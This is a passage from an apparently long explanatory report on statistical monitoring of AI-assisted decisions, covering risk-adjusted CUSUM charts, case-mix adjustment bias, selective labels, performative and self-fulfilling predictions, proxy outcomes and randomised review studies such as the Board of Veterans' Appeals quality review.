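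If the odds double, a risk of *p* becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so 5% becomes 9.5% and 40% becomes 57%. Each case receives a score *W*, which is the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome would be if the odds had doubled:

- after a bad outcome, *W* = ln(2 ÷ (1 + *p*))
- after a good outcome, *W* = ln(1 ÷ (1 + *p*))

At an expected risk of 5%, a bad outcome adds 0.64 and a good one subtracts 0.05. At 40%, a bad outcome adds 0.36 and a good one subtracts 0.34. The death of a patient who was expected to survive is thus stronger evidence of a problem than the death of a patient who was already very ill. The chart keeps a running total *X*, which can't fall below zero:

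*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

Six invented cases would change the total as follows.

| Case | Expected risk | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Good | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Bad | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 40% | Good | −0.34 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 40% | Bad | +0.36 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 5% | Bad | +0.64 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 5% | Good | −0.05 | 1.25 |

The total can't fall below zero, so a surgeon's good year can't mask a later bad month. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which Steiner and colleagues set at 4.5. Seven bad outcomes in a row, each at 5% risk, would reach it.

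On average, a case at 5% risk lowers the total by 0.014 if nothing is wrong and raises it by 0.017 if the odds have doubled. Even when nothing is wrong, the total will eventually reach any threshold by chance, so every chart produces false alarms. With a threshold of 4.5, Steiner and colleagues calculated an average of one false alarm per 9,600 operations, or about one every nine years at that centre. A doubling of the odds would trigger the alarm after an average of 215 operations, or about 11 weeks. By a standard approximation, lowering the threshold to 3.5 would shorten the average delay to about 160 operations but make false alarms nearly three times as frequent. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the gap between false alarms grows exponentially, so raising the threshold slightly prevents many false alarms and delays detection only modestly.

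The choice of scores also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. A simpler chart adds up observed minus expected deaths, so for a patient with a 5% risk of death, a death adds 0.95 and a survival subtracts 0.05. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe such charts as intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. But with the same rate of false alarms, a CUSUM using those scores needed 485 operations to detect the doubling. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons a simple chart while the more sensitive one runs in the background and raises the alarms.

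Steiner and colleagues also showed that charts can give false signals without risk adjustment. Trainee surgeons at the centre had a death rate of 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that they were outperforming their colleagues. Another signalled in late 1994 that an experienced surgeon was doing worse than expected. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees operated on lower-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on higher-risk ones.

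The same method can be applied to AI. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) simulated an AI system that predicts low blood pressure from a patient's current blood pressure and heart rate. At the 30th patient, the simulation changed both the patients and the relation between these inputs and the outcome. Separate charts tracked each input and the prediction errors, and an alarm came at the 35th patient. Separate charts help a hospital tell whether its patients have changed or the model no longer fits them. But the simulated change was large, and each outcome was known before the next patient arrived. For most AI-assisted decisions, the maturation time adds to the delay.

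### When adjustment increases bias

All these methods rely on the expected rate being right. Iezzoni's *Risk adjustment for performance measurement* recounts that critics objected to comparisons between London and provincial hospitals as early as 1864. The most obvious difficulty is still that records leave out much of what makes a case hard. For example, routine hospital data can include a diagnosis of pneumonia but not how severe it was.

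*Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested how well adjustment copes with such gaps. The researchers built artificial non-randomised comparisons from randomised trial data, so they knew what answer a fair comparison would give. None of the four case-mix adjustment methods they tried adequately removed the bias. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) report in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* that, on average, the unadjusted results were closer to those of the trials than the adjusted ones were.

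Case-mix adjustment can make comparisons between hospitals worse when a factor's relation to risk differs from one hospital to another, a point Mohammed and colleagues credit to Nicholl. Assuming that the relation is constant is called the constant risk fallacy, and the fallacy can arise in two ways.

One source of error in case-mix adjustment is uneven recording of patients' illnesses. Mohammed and colleagues imagine two hospitals with identical patients, identical care and 1,500 deaths each. Each patient has a comorbidity score from 0 to 6 for other illnesses, and the risk of death rises from 2% at a score of 0 to 57% at a score of 6. Hospital A records every illness. Hospital B leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are and its expected deaths fall to 743. On the usual scale, where 100 is average, A has a mortality ratio of 100 and B has one of 202. Adjustment therefore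 makes B's mortality look twice as high as A's, although the raw death counts were a fair comparison.

The other is a difference in practice. Emergency patients usually have a high risk of death, but some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 seriously ill emergency patients and 100 of them die, which matches the national average of 10%. It also admits 250 people with minor problems as emergencies, and none of them die. At the average risk, 125 deaths would be expected among the 1,250 patients, so the hospital's ratio is 80, which makes its care look better than it is.

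Mohammed and colleagues looked for these effects at four hospitals in the English West Midlands. They used the method of the Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London whose mortality ratios appeared in national newspapers. At all four hospitals, being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by more than the national model allowed for, and the excess ranged from 38% to 355%. The share of emergency patients who went home on the same day also varied, from 10% to 20%. Comorbidity scores had different effects at different hospitals, but these differences shrank as the hospitals began to record more diagnoses, as one would expect if recording had been the cause.

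Sex and deprivation had consistent effects, and the effect of age was nearly consistent. The paper offers a useful rule that a factor is suspect if its recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would stay the same, but the number of recorded illnesses might change.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied on behalf of the Dr Foster Unit that the extent of the error is what matters, and that the two-hospital example was extreme and artificial. Some evidence supports them. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, leaving comorbidity out of the model changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of trusts. Uneven recording of comorbidity therefore probably did not produce most of the gap between the four hospitals, whose ratios ran from 88 to 143. But the finding is not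 evidence about emergency admissions, where Mohammed and colleagues found much larger discrepancies.

A trust can start to investigate a rise in its mortality ratio by plotting observed and expected deaths separately. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for Shrewsbury and Telford, whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths were steady, so the rise came from a fall in expected deaths. Either the patients had become healthier or the hospital was recording fewer of their illnesses, and neither would mean that care had got worse.

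### How much of the rate is preventable

Even after perfect case-mix adjustment, hospital mortality ratios still include deaths that no hospital could have prevented. Girling, Hofer and Wu (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, modelled what share of the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of mortality ratios would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, which was their reading of earlier research, the share is at most 9%. If 15% are preventable, it could be as high as 30%.

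For example, a hospital might have 1,000 expected deaths, 60 of them preventable. If the preventable deaths doubled to 120, its ratio would rise to 1.06, just inside the 95% limits of a funnel plot. If 150 of the deaths had been preventable, doubling them would raise the ratio to 1.15, well outside the limits.

*When can we rely on outcome rates* (CLAHRC for Birmingham and Black Country, 2012), a plain-language summary of the model, advises the NHS to use adjusted rates to measure quality only if good care can prevent at least 15% of the bad outcomes. It suggests that bloodstream infections and pressure ulcers meet this threshold and hospital deaths do not. The threshold would differ for AI-assisted decisions, but the same principle applies. Only 7% of interval cancers in English breast screening are clear misses, so the adjusted interval-cancer rate is probably a poor guide to how well a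 clinic and its AI system read scans.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) checked the theory against case files in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. Experienced doctors reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 English trusts and judged 3.6% of them to have been probably avoidable. A mortality ratio ten points higher was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths judged avoidable (confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7).

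The study shows that avoidable deaths are a small share of all deaths. On Girling's model, that alone makes the ratio weak evidence about a hospital's care. The study does not quite prove that the ratio is useless, though many people read it that way. A typical trust had only three or four avoidable deaths in its sample, and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on which deaths were avoidable. Hogan and colleagues' interval also includes a difference of 0.5 points, which they had said beforehand would be clinically important.

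### Adjusted rates as a reason to look

Defenders of adjusted rates argue that a rate too weak to judge a hospital by can still be good enough to prompt an investigation. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also distinguish between rating organisations and deciding which ones to inspect. The English regulator used its indicators to select the trusts that seemed most at risk, and also inspected some at random.

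Girling's figures give this argument some support. About 2.5% of hospitals on a random list would belong to the worst group, so a list with 9% is almost four times as good. However, the list and the worst group are the same size in the model, so a list that is at most 9% correct also misses at least 91% of the worst hospitals. An inspector might accept many wasted visits, but a normal ratio is not good evidence that a hospital is free of problems. Random inspections are valuable because they can find some of the problems that the ratios miss.

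Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals that Mohammed and colleagues studied, provides evidence for both sides. Its ratio in 2005–06 was 127, and a public inquiry later found terrible failures of care there, so following up the high ratio would have been justified. But in 2009 a guide based on mortality data named it among the five most improved hospitals in the country. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* recounts that the regulator was calling the hospital "appalling" at about the same time.

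Whether the defenders' argument works therefore depends on what an organisation does after an alarm. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind a signal, because the model may have left out a risk the patient had, or another member of the team may have been at fault. An insurer could likewise have experts read a sample of case files after its adjusted reversal rate rises. Dismissing a contractor or withdrawing an AI system because of the ratio alone would be much harder to defend, and would give everyone involved a reason to manipulate the figures.

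### Over-adjustment

Leaving out an important factor biases the comparison. Adjusting for a factor that the AI system has changed can also bias it, because the adjustment may hide the failure that the organisation is looking for.

The clearest case is the system's own risk score. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts denials and predicts how likely each one is to be reversed. In the first year it predicts that 6% will be reversed, and 6% are. An update then makes it deny many borderline requests, and it predicts, again correctly, that 12% of the new denials will be reversed. If the insurer uses these predictions as its expected reversals, the ratio of observed to expected reversals is 1.00 in both years, and the adjustment hides the increase in mistaken denials. If the insurer had used a fixed model from the first year, based on facts about the patients, the ratio would have doubled.

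Adjusting for how the AI sorts cases can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital's AI system places 1,000 referred patients in an urgent or a routine queue. Each patient is ill enough to have a 2% chance of getting worse while waiting in the urgent queue and a 10% chance in the slower routine queue. A faulty update moves 300 patients from the urgent queue to the routine one.

| | Before the update | After the update |
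|---|---|---|
| Urgent queue | 800 | 500 |
| Routine queue | 200 | 500 |
| Patients who get worse | 16 + 20 = 36 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Ratio, adjusted for queue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio, adjusted for condition at referral | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Each queue performs as well as it did before, so adjusting for the queue hides the harm to the extra 24 patients, while adjusting for patients' condition at referral keeps it visible.

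An organisation that wants to judge its human reviewers fairly must adjust for the difficulty of the cases they receive. Suppose reviewers used to decide 700 easy cases, with errors in 1%, and 300 hard ones, with errors in 10%, for an overall error rate of 3.7%. If an AI system takes over the easy cases, the reviewers' error rate rises to 10%, although they are as careful as before. To judge the whole process, the organisation must adjust for the difficulty of all incoming cases, including those the AI decides. Steiner and colleagues describe a similar problem in surgery. When a trainee's operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's.

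AI can also change the records used for the adjustment. If Hospital B in the earlier example bought software that recorded every illness, its expected deaths would rise from 743 to 1,500 and its ratio would fall from 202 to 100, even though just as many patients died. The new ratio would be fairer in that case, but software that recorded illnesses too freely could make a bad hospital look good in the same way. People can also overstate patients' risk without software. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how difficult a patient's arteries are to operate on, partly because surgeons could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted.

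### Choosing the variables

A factor is a good candidate for adjustment if it affects the outcome, was settled before the AI-assisted process began, and would be recorded in the same way at any site. When applying the rule from Mohammed and colleagues to AI-assisted decisions, an organisation should also ask whether the factor's value would have been different under another version of the software. If so, the organisation should report the factor separately.

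| Factor | Suggested use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Service requested, age, outside doctor's diagnosis | Adjust | Settled before the AI sees the case |
| Other illnesses in the organisation's own records | Show results with and without adjustment | Recording varies and AI may change it |
| AI's risk score or confidence | Report outcomes for each range of scores | The AI produces it |
| Queue or level of human review | Report separately | The AI may determine it |
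| New documents supplied on appeal | Report these reversals separately | They arrive after the decision |
| Software version, site, contractor | Compare, never adjust | Their effect is what the organisation wants to know |

The hardest decision is whether to adjust for personal characteristics. Deprivation passed the test for consistent effects in the West Midlands, and a hospital in a poor area can fairly ask for it to be taken into account. But if an AI system wrongly denies poorer people's requests twice as often as other people's at every insurer, the average rate for poorer people already includes those errors, so each insurer's adjusted ratio will be close to 1 despite them.

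The inspector general's data include an example of this difficulty. Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. If residents made a fifth of one insurer's requests, its expected denial rate would be about 17%, and an actual rate of 17% would look normal after adjustment. The higher denial rate for residents might be justified, since they already receive some care where they live, or many of those denials might be wrong. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out the reasons for the gap. Until the reasons are known, an insurer should publish both denial rates alongside any adjusted total.

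## Theory and simulation: outcomes that the decision hides or changes

Case-mix adjustment corrects for differences between cases but uses the recorded outcomes as they are. Some decisions leave no outcome to record, and others change the outcome that the AI system predicted. Collecting more records of the same kind solves neither problem. Researchers have studied both largely through theory and simulation, because a simulation includes the outcomes that real records lack.

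### Selective labels

A lender that grants 600 of 1,000 applications never learns whether the other 400 applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have missed the hearing.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 540 | 60 |
| Loan refused | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown cells add up to 400, so the default rate, which is 10% among borrowers, could be anywhere from 6% to 46% among all applicants. The arithmetic is the same for insurance denials that nobody appealed, but an audit sample helps an insurer much more than it helps a lender. An expert can check an old denial against the coverage rules but cannot tell from a loan file whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

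The missing outcomes matter most when an AI system is more lenient than the people it advises. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a microlending company. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there were no records when it would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. If a system would grant 50 of the 400 refused loans in the example, those cases alone could make its error rate up to five percentage points higher or lower than the officers'.

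Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. They warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

The simplest remedy is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if officers relied on something outside the file, such as an applicant's evasive answers in an interview. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it can fail even when the file is complete. If officers refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no such borrowers to learn from. The paper suggests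 using the experts' own decisions where they are highly consistent, which assumes that the experts are right in those cases.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested corrections for sampling bias in both the training and the evaluation of credit models, and found correcting the evaluation much more promising. This is encouraging for monitoring teams, who usually can't retrain the model.

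### Lenient and strict decision-makers

If a lender assigns applications to its officers at random, the officers receive similar applicants on average. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 applications. The strict one grants 600 loans and 60 borrowers default, while the lenient one grants 700 and 80 default. The extra 100 loans came with 20 extra defaults, which suggests that borderline applicants default 20% of the time. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would have granted every loan that the strict one did. It doesn't show how often the 300 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused would have defaulted.

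*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* includes an example in which that assumption fails. Three judges each decide whether 1,000 people are liable for negligence, and 600 of the people really were negligent.

| | Found liable | Negligent and found liable | Diligent but found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 590 | 570 | 20 |
| Judge 2 | 540 | 420 | 120 |
| Judge 3 | 510 | 330 | 180 |

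Judge 1 finds 240 more negligent people and 160 fewer diligent people liable than Judge 3, a net difference of 80. The two judges differ mostly in accuracy, not strictness, so a researcher would be mistaken to treat those 80 as the borderline cases. An AI system that made some officers more accurate than others would distort comparisons between them in the same way.

### Randomisation

A lender can avoid that assumption by randomising which applications come with AI advice. D'Amour explains this using a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and applied to a pretrial experiment. Suppose officers working alone grant 600 loans out of 1,000, of which 540 are repaid, and officers with AI advice grant 650 out of another 1,000, of which 588 are repaid. Randomisation makes the two groups of applicants alike, so about the same number in each would repay if given a loan. The officers with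 AI advice therefore wrongly refused about 48 fewer people. They also granted two more loans that ended in default (62 against 60), so they made about 46 fewer errors overall, although nobody knows how many errors either group made in total.

This calculation still assumes that a loan has the same effect however the officer reached the decision, and that one applicant's loan doesn't affect whether another repays. It measures how well officers decide with the AI system's advice. D'Amour notes that the same data give only a range for how well the system would decide alone.

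The lender could also grant loans to 20 applicants chosen at random from the 100 refused applicants closest to the cut-off. If three defaulted, the estimated default rate for borderline applicants would be 15%, with a plausible range of 3% to 38%. The default rate among the other 300 refused applicants would remain unknown. The lender would bear most of the cost of this experiment, whereas a court that released defendants at random would impose the risk on other people.

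### Bounds

An organisation that can't randomise can state how different the unseen cases might be and calculate the resulting range of results. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy did this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) for a credit score, using personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. They measured the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect).

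If unfunded applicants would have defaulted as often as similar funded ones, the AUC was 0.637. If they might have been up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705. The score could be weak or moderately good, and more data from funded applicants would not show which.

Bounds can still support a firm conclusion. Among funded applicants, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those above the median. Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this gap could disappear across all applicants only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The bank's staff can debate whether 1.69 is realistic, which is easier than debating unobserved confounding in general. Liu and colleagues prove that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the observed data are sometimes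 enough to construct an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair than the current one, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

### Predictions that prevent the outcome

Performativity is a different problem, in which the outcome is visible but the prediction has changed it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of a serious infection without treatment. Doctors respond by treating all of them, which halves the risk, and 15 fall ill. Someone who compares the 30 predicted cases with the 15 observed would wrongly conclude that the model overpredicts twofold.

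The same mechanism can hide a real fault. If the patients' untreated risk has risen to 60% and the model still predicts 30%, treatment brings the number of cases down to 30 per 100 patients. The model's predictions then match the observed outcomes, even though it underestimates the untreated risk by half.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that models with the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate, so clinicians may lose trust in them. Correcting the apparent error could do more harm than leaving it. In the first example, if the hospital recalibrated the model to predict 15% and its doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they would stop treating this group and 30 patients would fall ill.

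### Predictions that come true

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. The figures below are invented and assume 100 patients with each type of tumour.

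| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| All survivors | 120 | 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A team monitoring only the AUC would report an improvement.

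Whether a rising AUC is a good or bad sign depends on which patients doctors treated before the model was introduced and which patients the model selects for treatment. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Model selects for treatment | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
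|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Checking calibration instead of AUC does not solve the problem. The paper proves that if a model predicts outcomes under past practice, and its predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, then using it has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect. A model that predicts the risk without treatment needs a different check.

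Doctors faced self-fulfilling predictions before AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients for whom doctors predict a poor outcome and then withdraw life support. The patients die, and nobody can find out whether the predictions were wrong. Retraining a model on such records can make the problem worse. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least 10%. Similar patients then die without the machine, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero.

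van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead of predictive accuracy alone. They concede that a before-and-after comparison can mistake other changes at the hospital for the model's effect, and they prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree about the value of trials but note that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

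### Monitoring untreated patients

Since treatment changes outcomes, a hospital might monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. Clinicians tend to treat patients with high predicted risks, so untreated patients are not typical, and the model's overall error rate among them can change just because clinicians have come to trust the model more. The paper therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk. Of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should fall ill, however few of them there are.

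The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk (and, if necessary, the same recorded characteristics) would have fared equally well if neither group had been treated. The second is that any difference between the two groups stays constant over time. For example, if clinicians leave healthier-looking patients untreated, perhaps only 20% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% fall ill. If that share later rises to 28%, the hospital can infer that risk has risen by eight percentage points, provided clinicians still choose patients in the same way.

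The researchers built a cumulative sum chart on this principle and tested it in simulations with a 10% false-alarm risk. When the fault was concentrated in patients with high predicted risks, detection took longer the more clinicians trusted the model, because they treated most of the patients who would have revealed the fault. A competing chart gave more weight to untreated patients of a kind that clinicians usually treat, so an untreated patient who had a 1% chance of going untreated counted as 100 patients. At the highest level of trust, this chart never detected the fault, even though the researchers had supplied it with the exact treatment probabilities.

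They also replayed hospital records for a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause is uncertain, because the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A version of the model that they continually retrained raised no alarm, but its AUC only rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which shows that a model can pass a calibration check and still be little better than chance at distinguishing patients who will have nausea from those who won't.

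### The readmission study

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways of monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. They considered three alarm criteria, each with two sources of data.

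| Alarm if | Assumptions when clinicians choose the follow-up | Assumptions when follow-up is random |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values are too low | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| Predictive values are too low in a chosen subgroup | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity |
| Predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Exchangeability | None |

Predictive values are the share of flagged patients who return to hospital and the share of unflagged patients who don't. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. Randomisation can guarantee this. Without it, a very accurate model makes positivity less likely, because clinicians follow its advice more closely. If follow-up is not random, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of clinicians' choices.

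In the simulations, patients' risk rose by either 10% or 20% at the 500th patient. The rise affected everyone, a known subgroup, or a group that the monitoring team had defined incorrectly. It applied either to patients with follow-up or to those without, which made 12 scenarios. The researchers set each chart's false-alarm risk to 10% over 4,000 patients.

A naive chart, which used the raw predictive values, was the fastest when the rise affected everyone but among the slowest in some other scenarios. It was fastest in the first case partly because clinicians' response to the model had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy before anything went wrong. Among the charts that allowed for the effect of treatment, the one designed to detect overly extreme risks consistently had the most power, and its advantage tended to be larger when the fault was small or confined to fewer patients.

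Assigning follow-up appointments at random sped up detection only when the fault concerned patients who received an appointment. When it concerned patients without one, randomisation slowed detection, because clinicians making their own decisions had sent more patients home without follow-up and so produced more of the relevant data. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that checking ordinary clinical data for overly extreme risk predictions was a reasonable strategy for this model.

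That conclusion is useful because a hospital would not have to randomise care, but it depends on exchangeability, which nobody can verify from the data. The criterion is also so strict that an alarm may reflect a flaw the model had from the start. Every scenario contained a real fault, so the comparison shows how quickly the charts detected faults, but not how often they would raise false alarms if their assumptions failed.

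### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

More recently, researchers have tried to establish whether a model is performative at all. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes hold-out sets, which are groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes provide an unbiased check, but the hospital has to withhold a possibly useful model from them. The review also covers CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that aims to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes.

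Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that an organisation can run before it has a model at all. Staff assign the predictions "yes" and "no" to cases at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the outcome rates in the groups, the number of cases needed in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] ÷ [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²]

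For rates of 30% and 15%, as in the infection example, *N* is about 60. At this size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 120 cases per group, or about 3,550 if treatment lowered the risk only from 30% to 27%.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that a given number of cases can't separate. Their test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss a model that helps half the patients and harms the other half. In medicine the greater obstacle is probably ethical, since doctors would be acting on randomly assigned predictions.

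### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even an outcome that is visible for every case and unaffected by the decision can be a poor proxy for the one that matters. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, call this problem outcome measurement error. Courts care about crime, but their risk tools predict re-arrest. Suppose 20% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, and police re-arrest half of them in the first district and a quarter in the second. A tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate defendants in the first district as twice as risky, and a monitoring team that scores it against re-arrests will find no error.

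The same gap can make good human judgement look bad. A screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while the social workers who use it assess whether the child is in danger now. Suppose they override 40 high-risk scores, and 12 of those children later enter foster care, but only four were in immediate danger. An evaluation based on foster placement would count 12 mistakes, although the workers made only four in assessing immediate danger. Guerdan and colleagues warn that an organisation could respond to the higher figure by pressing staff to defer to the tool.

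Measurement error often occurs alongside the other two problems. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some child welfare outcomes, including foster placement, are visible only for cases that staff select for investigation. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model predicted a high risk of readmission, so that the prediction directly affects the label.

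Reversals are also a proxy for wrong decisions, and incident reports are a proxy for harm. An organisation can use an audit sample to estimate how far each proxy differs from what it is meant to measure.

### What to record at decision time

All the corrections for hidden or altered outcomes need information that an organisation may be unable to reconstruct later, especially after a software update.

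| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| AI's recommendation, risk score and software version | Comparing cases with the same predicted risk |
| Final decision and who made it | Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers, and measuring how often people follow the AI |
| Treatment or service actually given, with its date | Telling a successful treatment from an overprediction |
| Other facts that influenced the decision | Making exchangeability more plausible |
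| Any random assignment and its probability | Weighting the observed cases correctly |

The final decision and the treatment need separate entries, because a doctor may order a drug that the patient never receives. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice, since this can explain why the model seems to have become less accurate.

For example, two hospitals each have 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, and a trial has established that treatment halves the risk. One hospital treats 90 of them and the other treats 10. If the model is accurate and the treated patients are typical, about 17 should fall ill at the first hospital and about 29 at the second. A count of 17 would be reassuring at the first hospital but a sign of overprediction at the second. Interpreting the count this way requires both hospitals to have recorded whom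 they treated.

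## Randomised studies: do reversals, reviews and outcomes agree?

When researchers randomly choose which cases receive a review or an AI system's advice, any difference between the two groups' later outcomes comes from the review or advice, or from luck. Researchers have run such experiments on veterans' benefits, bail, breast screening and primary care. In each field, they could compare a result known soon after the decision with one that took longer to appear. In the veterans' study, people made the decisions without AI.

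### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 cases a year in which US veterans dispute a decision about disability compensation or other benefits. A veteran who loses can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For more than a decade, a team of staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of the Board judges' draft opinions for legal errors. When they found one, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back.

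In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to compare drafts randomly selected for review with the rest. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the court sent decisions back. The researchers describe their estimates as precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

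The Board nevertheless reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by two of the researchers. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. Among decisions that both reviewed, the court found defective reasoning six times as often as the attorneys did.

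Selection explains part of the gap between 94% and the court's results, since veterans and their lawyers probably appeal the weaker decisions. But it can't explain all of it, because if the attorneys and the court had applied the same standard, the court would have sent back very few of the decisions the attorneys had passed.

The attorneys' standard was much narrower. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the Board's reviewers look for errors the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the review attorneys and their chief must agree on an error before they can tell the judge about it. The court also sends decisions back when the Board has not explained its findings adequately, and such problems account for about three-quarters of the reasons for return in the Board's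 data.

The invented figures below show how the two measures can diverge.

| Problem with the decision | Decisions | Appealed | Sent back by the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undebatable error | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Inadequate explanation only | 340 | 65 | 65 |
| Neither | 600 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

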